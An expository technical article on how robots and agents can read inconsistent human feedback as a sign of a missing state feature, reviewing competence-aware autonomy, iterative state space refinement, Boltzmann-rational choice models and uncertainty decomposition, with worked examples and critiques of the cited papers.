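# Unpredictable human feedback as a sign of a missing feature

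## How agents learn from feedback and what a missing feature does

Many robots and software agents learn what people want from their responses, such as approving or refusing an action, taking over the controls, or choosing between two options. An agent usually gets better at predicting these responses as it collects more of them. When it does not, one explanation is that the person is reacting to something missing from the agent's description of the situation.

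Suppose a robot that delivers packages to offices on a university campus comes to a closed door and asks a person whether it may open it. The robot's description of the door includes only that it is closed. The person considers the door's weight, approving light doors and refusing heavy ones. If the robot meets as many heavy doors as light ones, its records show about half approvals and half refusals for what looks like one situation. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* to introduce a method for finding what is missing from the description. Once the description includes door size, all the approvals fall on light doors and all the refusals on heavy ones. A follow-up paper by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, explains that the person refuses heavy doors because the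 robot might damage itself on them.

### Basic terms

A *feature* is one measurable aspect of a situation, such as a door's size, its colour, or whether it opens with a push or a pull. The agent's *state* describes the situation by listing the values of the features its planner currently uses. These features are *active*, and those that the sensors supply but the planner does not use are *inactive*. In the example, "open or closed" is active and size is inactive. Size is also a *missing feature*, because the person's feedback depends on it and the state leaves it out.

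A *feedback signal* is one response from a person. The campus robot can receive four: approval or disapproval when it asks beforehand, an override when a supervising person takes control, and no signal. The robot uses the signals it has received to estimate how likely each one is for a given state and action. It plans using this estimate, called its *feedback profile*. If the profile gives a one-half chance of approval at a closed door, the robot plans as if half of its requests there will leave it standing where it was. It may then choose a detour, or leave every door to a person, including the light doors it could have opened alone.

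Behind the signals, Basich and colleagues assume a fixed rule, which assigns one correct signal to each action once all the features that the person uses are known. *Consistency*, written c, is the probability that the person gives the signal that this rule calls for. In their campus simulations the person follows the rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks a signal at random, so c is at least 0.95. (The papers themselves write ε, which in the 2020 paper is the error rate and in the follow-up is the consistency.)

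A designer may leave out door size even when the sensors report it, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million, most of which make no difference to any decision. Other features are left out because they look irrelevant to the task. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that waits behind a parked truck until it can safely pass. The cars queuing behind it do not affect whether the manoeuvre succeeds, so an engineer has no technical reason to include them. The person in the driver's seat may still feel pressure from the queue and take over, so a feature can affect the feedback without affecting what the car is able to do.

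### How a rule turns into a coin toss

The arithmetic is the law of total probability, which says that the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each sub-case, weighted by how common the sub-cases are. Let w be the share of light doors among the closed doors that the robot meets. The person approves a light door with probability c, and approves a heavy one only by mistake, with probability 1 − c. So:

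P(approval | closed) = w · c + (1 − w) · (1 − c)

With equal numbers of light and heavy doors, w is one half and the right-hand side equals one half for every value of c. The robot therefore records the same average approval for a person who never makes a mistake as for one who answers by tossing a coin. When the doors are less evenly mixed, the average moves away from one half but is still misleading. If 80% of the doors are light and c is 0.95, the robot records approval 77% of the time, as it would for a person who wants every door opened and gives the wrong answer 23% of the time.

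Adding door size undoes the averaging. In the even case, the robot goes from one state with a 50/50 split to two states, each with a 95/5 split. Its uncertainty about the next answer drops from 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, to about 0.29 bits, even though the person behaves exactly as before.

### The noisily rational model of choice

A single number for consistency treats all mistakes as equally likely. People seem more likely to slip when two options are nearly as good as each other, and the standard model in this field, called noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational choice, builds that in. It assumes a *reward* r, a number for how much the person wants each outcome. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it for definite outcomes, the probability that the person picks option x is

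P(x) = exp(β · r(x)) / Σ exp(β · r(y))

where the sum runs over every option y that the person could have picked. The parameter β says how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is completely random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best.

Suppose the robot asks whether to open a light door, and the person values opening it at 1 and refusing at 0. With β at 0.1, the formula gives a probability of approval of about 52%, which is hard to tell from a coin toss. With β at 3, the probability is about 95%. If the door is instead a borderline case, where opening it is worth only 0.1 more than refusing, the same person with β still at 3 approves about 57% of the time.

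The formula also applies to feedback that isn't an answer to an explicit question. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of feedback amount to a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options, and that each choice is evidence about the reward. In a comparison, the person picks one of two behaviours. A person who presses the off switch has picked "stop here and stay still" over "carry on as planned", and one who pushes a robot's arm has picked that push over all the others they could have made.

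Suppose opening a heavy door is worth −1 to the person and everything else stays as before. The person now has strong preferences about every door. A robot that has the feature "closed" but not "heavy" must assign the same reward to opening any closed door, and it must fit that reward to feedback that is half approvals and half refusals. The formula gives a probability of one half only if β is zero or if opening and refusing are worth the same. So the robot must wrongly conclude either that the person answers at random or that the person does not care whether the door is opened.

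Which of the two conclusions the agent reaches depends on how it treats β. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains language models on people's choices between outputs, the usual practice is to fix β in advance as a measure of overall noisiness, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). The common pairwise version, the Bradley–Terry model, sets it to 1. If β is fixed above zero, the agent can only conclude that the person "does not care". Estimating β from the data allows the other conclusion, but β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that β therefore cannot be identified without some known reward to calibrate against. Some robots still estimate β continually and treat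 a low value as a warning that they may be missing a feature.

The Boltzmann formula is a convention with some theory behind it. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the model that assumes the least about a person who, on average, chooses an option within some margin of the best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, such as random-utility models, in which the person always picks the best option but each option's value varies from one occasion to the next. The RLHF survey also describes a mixed model in which the person follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. None of these models by itself supplies a feature that the reward leaves out.

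### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Whether an agent should try to predict the person better depends on the kind of uncertainty it faces. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the usual distinction with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would answer only the second. Uncertainty that more information would remove is *reducible*, or epistemic, and what remains because of chance in the process itself is *irreducible*, or aleatoric.

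At first, the closed door seems to be a case of chance, like the coin. After 30 requests, the robot's estimate of the approval rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and after 3,000 requests the error is below 1 point. But the estimate approaches one half, so more records of the same kind don't make the next answer any easier to predict.

Recording the door's size also removes most of the apparent randomness in the feedback. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with two groups of data points that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. They conclude that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setting, including which features are available. Adding a feature also makes the model harder to fit and means it needs more data. In the robot's case, 60 records of one state become 30 records of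 each of two states.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, turns this into a rule of thumb: collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, and measuring more features per sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Adding features reduces aleatoric uncertainty only on average, and it can rise in some states. Suppose nine in ten closed doors are light and always approved, while the tenth is of medium weight and approved half the time. Without weight as a feature, the robot can predict approval with 95% confidence for every closed door. Adding weight makes the medium doors a separate state with a 50/50 record, so the robot's predictions for those doors become less certain.

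The definition of irreducible uncertainty is less settled than the rule of thumb suggests. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one definition that limits aleatoric uncertainty to what no possible model could remove, because the data lack the features needed for the prediction. On that definition, a missing feature is what makes uncertainty irreducible. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that whether uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on what a practitioner is able and willing to do. Variation between human annotators usually counts as irreducible, but if unclear guidelines cause some of it, rewriting them will reduce it.

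Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this dependence. He constructs a prediction problem in which a hidden yes-or-no fact determines the answer but leaves no trace in the training data. More training data doesn't help, but one observation from another source removes the uncertainty entirely. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: what no data would remove, what more of the same data would remove, and what only a different source of data would remove. The robot's uncertainty about the weight of the door in front of it is much the same. It can learn about the weight from one reading of the size sensor, but not from thousands more records marked "closed". An agent with unpredictable feedback therefore needs to know which other sources it has, and whether any of them bears on what the person is reacting to.

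### Four readings of unpredictable feedback

The record of half approvals and half refusals is compatible with several explanations, and each sends the agent's designer in a different direction.

Basich and colleagues assume that the person is largely consistent, so they take feedback that looks random as a sign that the agent's state is missing a feature. They call a state *indiscriminate* when, for at least one action, the agent cannot predict any feedback signal with enough confidence. They then search the inactive features for one that separates the person's answers.

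That search presupposes that the feature is already on the list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) covers the harder case in which it is missing. A robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person who fears a spill pushes the arm away. The robot's reward is built from a small set of hand-made features, none of which is distance from the laptop, so no weighting of them can explain the push. The robot's *hypothesis space*, the set of all goals or reward functions it can consider, doesn't contain a correct one. The robot treats a low estimate of β as a sign of this problem, rather than as the usual sign that the person is careless.

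An agent can also have the right feature and still be unable to predict the person, because the teaching was incomplete. In one building of the simulated campus, door colour matches door size perfectly. If a robot records both but has learned only in that building, its data fit a rule about size and a rule about colour equally well. When it meets a door elsewhere with the "light" colour and a heavy frame, the two rules give opposite predictions. Size is then an *underspecified* feature, meaning that the agent has it but the person's teaching did not cover it well enough to establish its role. Searching for new sensors would waste effort here, and a few well-chosen examples would help more.

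The remaining explanation is that the variation is what it appears to be, either noise or disagreement. The person may be tired or undecided, or two people with different rules may be answering the same robot. If one supervisor approves every door, the other refuses every door, and they share the work equally, half the responses are again approvals, and door size explains none of the variation. Some evidence of such differences comes from real driving. In their 2022 article, Basich and colleagues report a preliminary analysis of when two safety drivers overrode a prototype autonomous car. One of the car's features had a correlation of −0.55 with a certain type of override for one driver and only −0.17 for the other, and they conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone. They also take the generally weak correlations with the same overrides as a sign that the car's model lacks features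 the drivers use. However, they state that no correlation exceeds 0.4 in size, which the −0.55 in their own table contradicts.

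## The view that unpredictable feedback marks a missing feature

Basich and colleagues infer a missing feature by assuming that the person's feedback is reliable. Suppose the person gives the correct signal at least 95% of the time when the robot's state, its description of the situation, includes everything the person considers. One signal must then make up at least 95% of the long-run feedback in that state. If the robot has plenty of records for a state and the most common signal makes up only 60% of them, the state must be missing something the person considers.

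The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt the assumption. The assumption fails if the supervisor is undecided, or if two supervisors with different rules answer the same robot. Also, a missing feature does not always make feedback unpredictable. If one closed door in twenty is heavy, a robot that ignores size still gets approval about 90% of the time. It may never detect that a feature is missing, even though the person refuses nearly every heavy door.

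### Competence-aware systems

Basich and colleagues designed their method for a kind of planner they call a *competence-aware system*. At each step of a task, the planner chooses an action and a *level of autonomy*, which determines what the person does while the robot acts. The campus robot has four levels.

| Level | What the person does | Signals the robot can receive |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | No signal |
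| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | Override, no signal |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No signal |

The planner uses the feedback profile to forecast what will happen. If the robot asks to open a door, the predicted probability of approval is the probability that it gets to try. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Under supervision, the forecast combines what the robot would do if left alone with an estimate of what the person would do after taking over. Each level also has a drawback, such as taking up the supervisor's time.

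The system's *competence* for an action in a given state is the best level it could choose if it knew exactly how likely each response was. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and the person, and a supervisor who distrusts a capable robot will lower it. The system is *level-optimal* in a state when it uses the level equal to its competence there. Most of the experiments measure the share of states in which the system is level-optimal.

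In their 2022 article, Basich and colleagues prove that a system that keeps receiving feedback everywhere eventually becomes level-optimal in every state. The guarantee covers only the states the system can tell apart. They give the example of a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and whose state does not include the type of door. A supervisor who approves only push doors seems to answer at random, so the robot settles on the level of autonomy that suits the average door. It is then level-optimal for the state "closed door" but still asks for help with push doors it could open alone.

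### Indiscriminate states

Formally, a state s is indiscriminate if, for at least one action a,

max λ(σ | s, a) ≤ 1 − δ

where λ(σ | s, a) is the probability that the feedback profile gives to signal σ, and the maximum runs over all the signals. The designer chooses δ, which the later papers call the *discrimination slack*. The quantity 1 − δ is the confidence that the robot needs before it treats a state as predictable.

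If the person's consistency is c and there are n possible signals, δ has to satisfy

1 − c < δ < 1 − 1/n

With c at 0.95 and four signals, δ lies between 0.05 and 0.75, so the required confidence lies between 25% and 95%. A requirement above 95% could flag states that already include every feature the person uses. A requirement below 25% would flag nothing, since the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is always at least 25%. The useful range is narrower at a closed door, where the robot can receive only approval or disapproval. One of these must have a probability of at least 50%, so a requirement below 50% would flag nothing there.

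Basich and colleagues report setting δ to 0.95 in their 2020 campus experiments and repeat the figure in their 2021 follow-up, but it is outside their own range for four signals. Taken literally, this setting would flag a state only if every signal had a probability of 5% or less, which is impossible. The search would then have stopped at its first step. Since it did add features, 0.95 is probably the required confidence, which makes δ equal to 0.05. That value is just inside the range, because the simulated person answers at random 5% of the time and some random answers are correct, so c is slightly above 0.95.

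Choosing δ within the allowed range means weighing the added features that come with a high required confidence, which enlarge the state space and slow planning, against the real differences that a low one leaves undetected. For example, when 80% of the closed doors are light, the robot records 77% approval, so it would flag the state if it required 80% confidence but not if it required 70%. The designer also needs a good estimate of c to know how high the required confidence can be.

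A state with few records can look unpredictable by chance. The 2020 version therefore uses only combinations of state and action with at least 30 records, and the later versions test how likely the records would be if the person were consistent.

### The refinement algorithm

Basich and colleagues call the search *iterative state space refinement*. One round goes as follows:

1. The robot lists the indiscriminate states that have enough data and picks one at random. If there are none, it stops.
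2. It splits its feedback records into a training set and a validation set. In the campus experiments the split is 75% to 25%.
3. Using the training records for the chosen state, it ranks the inactive features by how closely they go with the person's signals.
4. For each of the top k candidates, it trains a new feedback profile that includes the candidate.
5. It tests the new profiles on the validation set and keeps the best one.
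6. If this profile beats the current one by a set margin, α, the robot makes the new feature active.
7. It recalculates the feedback profile for the enlarged state space and plans again.

A feature or set of features that improves the profile by at least α is a *discriminator*. The search reuses feedback the robot already has, so the person does no extra work. The robot also keeps its existing model of what its actions do. Basich and colleagues assume that this model is accurate wherever the person would let the robot act alone, and that the person steps in everywhere else.

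The versions differ in how they rank candidates. In 2020, Basich and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities vary together on a scale from −1 to 1. For each value of a feature, such as "light", the robot calculates the correlation with each feedback signal. It keeps the one with the largest absolute value, because a strong negative correlation is as informative as a strong positive one. It then adds these up over all the feature's values and divides by the size of the feature set. In the example with equal numbers of light and heavy doors and c at 0.95, "light" has a correlation of 0.9 with approval and "heavy" has one of −0.9. A colour unrelated to size would have a correlation near zero.

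The 2021 and 2022 versions use minimum redundancy, maximum relevance (mRMR), a standard method of feature selection. It favours features that are closely related to the signals and penalises those that mostly duplicate a feature it has already picked. This helps when the robot chooses several features at once. If door colour mostly repeats door size, mRMR will avoid picking both, though it may still pick colour first.

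The later versions also judge the retrained profiles by the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. For two signals, with approval as the "positive" one, it is

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the approvals and disapprovals that the profile predicts correctly. FP counts disapprovals that it predicts as approvals, and FN counts the reverse. A perfect profile scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0. When 80% of the closed doors are light, a robot that ignores size and always predicts approval is right 77% of the time, but its coefficient is 0 by convention. Adding size raises the accuracy to 95% and the coefficient to about 0.86, so the coefficient reflects the improvement much better than accuracy does.

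The required margin also changed. In 2021 the new profile needed a coefficient above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than the old profile's. Basich and colleagues explain that a stricter test might reject a feature that matters in only a few states. In 2022 the coefficient only had to be positive, but it had to be at least 0.2 higher than the old profile's.

### Features that matter only in combination

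Ranking features one at a time can miss two features that only matter together. Suppose the person approves a door whenever the robot can push it open, which depends on both the direction the door opens and the side the robot is standing on. The robot's sensors detect both, but its planner doesn't use them.

| | Robot outside the room | Robot inside the room |
|---|---|---|
| Door opens inward | Push: approve | Pull: refuse |
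| Door opens outward | Pull: refuse | Push: approve |

This is an *exclusive-or* pattern. If the four cases are equally common, the person approves half of the inward-opening doors, half of the outward-opening ones, and half of the requests from each side. Each feature therefore has zero correlation with approval, and a ranking by single features places both no higher than an irrelevant feature such as the colour of the carpet. Yet the two features together make the person's answer 95% predictable. Standard mRMR does not solve this, because it also measures the relevance of each feature separately.

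The correlations are exactly zero only when the cases balance. If the robot approaches 80% of the doors from outside, the person approves 77% of the inward-opening doors and 23% of the others. The robot would then add the opening direction in one round and its own position in the next. When the cases are nearly balanced, the effect is too weak to pass validation. If half the doors open each way and all the validation records come from such doors, the robot would have to approach from the same side at least 61% of the time for the opening direction to reach the margin used in 2022.

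Basich and colleagues anticipate the problem, so they define a discriminator as a subset of the inactive features. They suggest starting with single features and moving to larger subsets until one works. This would succeed with the doors, because each of the four combinations in the table has a correlation of about 0.52 with approval or refusal. But the number of candidates grows quickly, from 45 pairs and 120 triples with ten inactive features to 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples with fifty. The robot needs enough records to test them all, and with so many candidates, some will fit the training data by chance.

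### Tests on a simulated campus

The 2020 experiments of Basich and colleagues use a delivery robot that must deal with doors and crosswalks. At first, its planner accounts only for whether a door is open and how much traffic there is at a crosswalk. The simulated supervisor also accounts for a door's size and opening mechanism, and the visibility at a crosswalk.

The available features include decoys that the supervisor ignores, such as door colour, which matches size in one building. Visibility at a crosswalk matches whether the street is one-way, with one exception. Basich and colleagues wanted to see whether the search would pick the features that the supervisor used or ones that only correlated with them. They retrained the profile with only the top-ranked candidate each time (k = 1), so validation could reject a decoy but could not replace it with the runner-up in the same round.

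In one experiment, each delivery had a random start and destination. The refining robot came close to 100% level-optimality, across all states and across the states it had visited. A robot with a fixed set of features improved by only a few percentage points across all states. The refining robot also needed far fewer signals from the supervisor, and its cost predictions became nearly exact.

The other experiment used one route throughout, and the search found no crosswalk feature. The route had only one crosswalk, and its visibility never changed, so it could not explain any variation in the feedback. The refining robot still did much better than the fixed one, which chose the right level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited and had used over 100 more signals by the same point. The missing feature would matter once the robot had to use a second crosswalk.

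Random routes also make the decoys easier to reject. Colour matches size in only one building, so a robot that visits the other buildings collects evidence against colour. A harder test would have kept the robot where the decoy and the real feature always agreed.

In the 2021 follow-up, Basich and colleagues had the supervisor also consider pedestrian traffic at crosswalks, which the robot could not measure and could only estimate from the time of day. Over 200 deliveries, the search added size, opening mechanism, visibility and time of day, but no decoys. The refining robot reached roughly 100% level-optimality across all states and over 90% across visited states. The first figure is less impressive because even the fixed robot started at about 93%, as most states contain no obstacle and any robot can get them right. The number of signals needed from the supervisor is more informative. It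 was levelling off for the refining robot by the end but kept growing at a constant rate for the fixed robot.

The time of day is useful only when it predicts pedestrian traffic. On a public holiday, the robot would wrongly predict crowds at noon. Basich and colleagues warned in 2020 that such proxies can cause problems wherever the correlation does not hold.

They also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small mobile robot, in a space with push doors and pull doors. At first the robot took the shortest path and needed help with a pull door. After adding door type as a feature, it went through a push door but then tried another pull door, because it could not yet tell whether the supervisor objected to all pull doors or only the first one. After a second refusal, it took a longer path that used only push doors. The demonstration covers one layout and three paths, so it shows that the method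 can run on a physical robot but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

### Tests with simulated drivers

The 2022 experiments by Basich and colleagues use two simulations of self-driving cars. In one, the car navigates a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. In the other, it has to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. The navigation simulation has six inactive features: a vehicle behind the car, a vehicle on its left, a vehicle on its right, whether the car has been waiting, daylight and weather. The obstacle simulation has the same inactive features except for the vehicles on the left and right.

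The people in the car are programs with fixed rules, plus some random noise:

- "Cautious" distrusts the car in bad conditions. When the car has to pass an obstacle, this person takes over in snow, or in rain at night.
- "Conscientious" worries about holding up other drivers and takes over when the car waits with a vehicle behind it.
- "Rushed" takes over when the car has been stuck waiting, chooses to stop, or fails to go when it has priority. This person appears only in the obstacle simulation.

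None of the inactive features changes what the car can do in the simulation, so they affect only the feedback.

On the navigation map, the refining car became level-optimal in all the states it visited, for both Cautious and Conscientious, and it added only features that they used. In the obstacle simulation, it reached 100% or nearly 100% level-optimality on visited states with fewer than 50 signals for each of the three people. Some of these people's rules combine features, such as rain and darkness, but they are not exclusive-or patterns. Rain alone makes an override more likely, so ranking features individually can detect it.

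The car without refinement had a different problem in the obstacle simulation. It could not tell good conditions from bad ones, so it learned to hand over control completely in a large part of the state space, which was right in only some conditions. It then stopped receiving feedback, because a car that never acts gives the person nothing to override. The same could happen to a refining car that gave up control before it had enough records to search.

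In all these simulations, the person follows a fixed rule, and the robot's sensors supply every feature in that rule, or a good proxy for it. The results are strong evidence that the search works under those conditions, but they don't show how often real supervisors meet them. A list of four or six candidate features is also much easier to search than the output of a real car's sensors.

### The proof that refinement succeeds in the limit

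The three papers offer versions of the same theoretical guarantee. Suppose that:

- the robot has access to every feature that the person uses;
- the person's consistency is at least c, and their behaviour does not change;
- the robot keeps receiving feedback for every combination of state and action;
- δ is in the allowed range.

Then there is a time after which no state is indiscriminate.

The proof in the 2021 and 2022 papers has two cases. In the first, all the features the person uses are already active. By the law of large numbers, the feedback profile approaches the person's true probabilities. In every state the correct signal has a probability of at least c, which is above 1 − δ, so eventually the robot flags nothing. In the second case, some of these features are still inactive and an indiscriminate state remains. According to the proof, some subset of the inactive features must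 then be a discriminator, and the algorithm adds it. The list of features is finite, so this can happen only a finite number of times before the first case applies.

The claim about discriminators does not follow from the definitions. A discriminator must improve the feedback profile by at least α, and the algorithm measures that improvement over all the validation data. Suppose a missing feature matters only at one crosswalk, which supplies 1% of the feedback. Adding the feature might raise accuracy there from 50% to 95%, but overall accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point. If α is 0.05, the feature will fail the test no matter how much data the robot collects, and the crosswalk will stay indiscriminate. The theorem needs either an α small enough for the rarest state that matters or a test that measures the improvement within that state.

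The proof also assumes that the search will find the right subset. In the 2020 version, Basich and colleagues justify this by stating that features that cause the feedback will have a correlation near 1 with some signal, and at least as high a correlation as any other feature. This is false for single features, and not only in exclusive-or cases. Suppose the person approves a door only if it is both light and a push door. Half the doors are light and half are push doors, independently of each other, and the building's owner has painted exactly the doors with both properties green. With c at 0.95, size and mechanism each have a correlation of about 0.50 with approval, while colour, which the person ignores, has a correlation of 0.87. Even if the robot scores size and mechanism as a pair, the combination "light and push" only ties with "green".

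A robot that adds colour to its model in this building will predict the person correctly 95% of the time. It no longer has an indiscriminate state, so the search ends, and the theorem's conclusion holds even though the robot added the wrong feature. When the robot reaches a building painted in different colours, the feedback may become unpredictable again and restart the search. Until then, the robot will treat heavy green doors as safe to open. The theorem guarantees only predictability, and a robot that used every feature from the start would also satisfy it.

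The remaining conditions are also demanding. The single-route experiment shows what happens when the robot does not see enough of its environment. Availability is an even stronger requirement, since according to the 2020 paper the robot may lack some or all of the features that the person uses. Timing can also cause trouble, because the method links each signal to the state in which the robot received it, but a person may react to what they expect the robot to do next. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation on these systems, lists this link between signal and state as an assumption to relax and proposes a model of feedback that anticipates the robot's behaviour.

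### When a new feature makes a state less predictable

In 2021 and 2022, Basich and colleagues also claimed that adding a discriminator will never make a predictable state indiscriminate, which they call "trivially true". If the new feature does not affect a state, the state's feedback profile stays the same. If it does, the robot replaces the state with several new ones, so the original no longer exists and cannot become indiscriminate.

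This settles the matter only by definition. As with the medium-weight doors, splitting a state can leave one part less predictable than the whole. Suppose the robot requires 85% confidence and a state has 90 approvals in 100 requests, so the state passes. The robot then adds a feature that it needs elsewhere, which splits the 100 records into one group with 80 approvals out of 80 and another with 10 out of 20. The second group is an indiscriminate state, although the original state was not.

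The new feature is still worth having because it lowers average uncertainty about the next answer from 0.47 bits to 0.20 and lets the robot act with more confidence in 80% of the cases. If the person is as consistent as the method assumes, the even split in the other 20% means a second feature is missing, which could not be seen from the 90% average. The robot can look for it in a later round, but under the 2020 rule of at least 30 records, it would first need ten more.

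The 2020 definition was worse in this respect because it required that a discriminator not make any predictable state indiscriminate, which would have ruled out the feature in this example. The later versions drop that condition, so the robot can accept the feature. The number of indiscriminate states can therefore rise for a while as the model improves, and such a rise is not a sign that refinement has failed.

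### Overrides by two safety drivers

Of the feedback in the three papers, only the two safety drivers' overrides came from people who were not following a preset rule. Basich and colleagues counted an override when the driver braked or accelerated while the car was driving under supervision. Their table gives the correlation between three types of override and each of eleven features in the car's planning model, but does not name the features.

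Basich and colleagues claim that no correlation exceeds 0.4 in size, but two do, at −0.549 and −0.410, both for the second driver and the third type of override. The seventh and eighth features also have identical figures for the second driver, which may be a copying error. They call the analysis preliminary and do not report how many overrides it covers, so it is hard to tell which differences are due to chance.

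Even if every figure were below 0.4, the car's model might still include every feature the drivers used. Suppose a driver overrides 95% of the time when three conditions all hold and 5% of the time otherwise, and that each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. Each of the three features then has a correlation of only about 0.30 with the override, even though the car's model includes all of them. A better test would fit a feedback profile to all eleven features together and measure how well it predicts new overrides. If it predicted them poorly, a missing feature would be more plausible, though inconsistent driving could also explain the result.

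The table better supports their other conclusion, that the drivers differ. For the first type of override, the two drivers' correlations are close on two features (0.375 and 0.384 on one, −0.379 and −0.372 on the other). For the second type, their correlations have opposite signs on the first feature (−0.146 and 0.255) and the third (0.267 and −0.197). If the car pooled the data from both drivers, these effects would partly cancel out, and the feedback would look less predictable than either driver's own behaviour.

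In that case the missing feature would be the driver's identity. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, add to the planner's state who is on duty and their condition, such as busy or tired. In their example, a robot can ask a remote operator to steer it across ice to a destination worth 100 points, or take a safe route to one worth 10. Half the time the operator is an expert, who can manage the ice, and otherwise an apprentice, who usually cannot. A planner that does not distinguish between them estimates the operator's chance of success at about 50% and always takes the safe route. A planner with the operator's identity in its state chooses the 100-point destination whenever an expert is available. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the system can fully observe these facts about the operator, so their method still depends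 on the missing feature being available.

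## The view that the agent should doubt all its hypotheses

The search that Basich and colleagues propose can only find a feature that the robot's sensors already supply. If the sensors don't supply the missing feature, the robot needs another way to notice that it has misunderstood the person. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, suggest that the robot check how well its best explanation fits what the person did, and learn little or nothing from that input if the fit is poor.

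In one example, a robot arm is carrying a cup, and a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot's model includes the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from people. Her push also brings the cup a little closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the cup lower and carries it lower for the rest of the task, which gives her a second mistake to correct.

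The error comes from how Bayesian reward learning works. The robot starts with a probability for each goal in its hypothesis space. It multiplies each one by the probability of the person's input under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaling preserves which goals fit better than others but removes any sign that they all fit poorly. Suppose two goals start out equally likely, and one gives the push a probability of 1 in 1,000 while the other gives it 1 in 10,000. The first goal ends up with 91%, exactly as it would if the two probabilities had been 50% and 5%.

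### Estimating β and the goal together

The proposed remedy uses β, the parameter in the Boltzmann formula that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. Bobu and colleagues use costs, which the person wants to keep low, instead of rewards. A goal is a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and the cost C of an outcome is mainly the weighted sum of its feature values. The formula then takes −C(u) in place of the reward and gives P(u | θ, β), the probability that the person gives input u.

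Most current Bayesian methods for inferring goals from behaviour require the designer to choose β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, instead treat β as a second unknown. The robot keeps a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of goal and β, and updates it after each input:

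new b(θ, β) = P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β) / (the same product summed over all combinations)

They call β the robot's *situational confidence*. If some goal explains the input well, a high β makes that input more likely, so the update gives more weight to high values of β. If every goal explains the input badly, a high β makes it very unlikely, so the update gives more weight to low values.

Only the product of β and the weights affects the predictions, so Bobu and colleagues require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. This makes the β values of different goals comparable.

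Suppose the robot considers only two goals, keeping the cup low and keeping it away from a laptop. The person can push the arm in one of three directions or leave it alone. A push that achieves the goal has a cost of 0, leaving the arm alone has a cost of 1, and a wasted push has a cost of 2. Pushing the arm away from the body also lowers the cup slightly, so if the goal is to keep the cup low, its cost is 1.5 instead of 2.

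| What the person does | Cost if the goal is "keep low" | Cost if the goal is "avoid the laptop" |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes down | 0 | 2 |
| Pushes away from the laptop | 2 | 0 |
| Pushes away from their body | 1.5 | 2 |
| Leaves the arm alone | 1 | 1 |

The person pushes the arm away from their body. With β fixed at 3, this push has a probability of 1.0% under "keep low" and 0.2% under "avoid the laptop". The robot therefore raises the probability of "keep low" from 50% to 82%, and a second, similar push raises it to 95%.

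Now suppose that β could be 0.1, 1 or 3, and that the robot starts by treating all three as equally likely.

| | Before any input | After one push down | After one push away from the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 33% | 24% | 68% |
| β = 1 | 33% | 31% | 30% |
| β = 3 | 33% | 45% | 2% |
| Goal is "keep low" | 50% | 85% | 55% |

After the push away from the body, most of the probability moves to the lowest β, and the robot's belief about the goal hardly changes. A second such push brings the probability of the lowest β to 82% and leaves that of "keep low" at 55%.

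The low β weakens the learning. At β = 0, the formula gives every input the same probability under every goal, so no input can be evidence for one goal over another. At β = 0.1, the push still has nearly the same probability under both goals, 24% under one and 23% under the other.

The robot also learns more slowly from input it does understand. With β fixed at 3, a single push down would have raised the probability of "keep low" to above 99% instead of 85%. Slower learning may be acceptable when data are scarce. In simulated grid worlds, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that learning from few demonstrations worked better with a β below the demonstrator's true value, and that a slight underestimate was generally safer than an overestimate.

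The designer sets a threshold for β, and the robot raises a flag if the most likely β is below it for every goal. One goal that explains the input well is therefore enough to prevent a flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot flags the push away from the body but not the push down. The right threshold depends on the units of the features, and Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set it.

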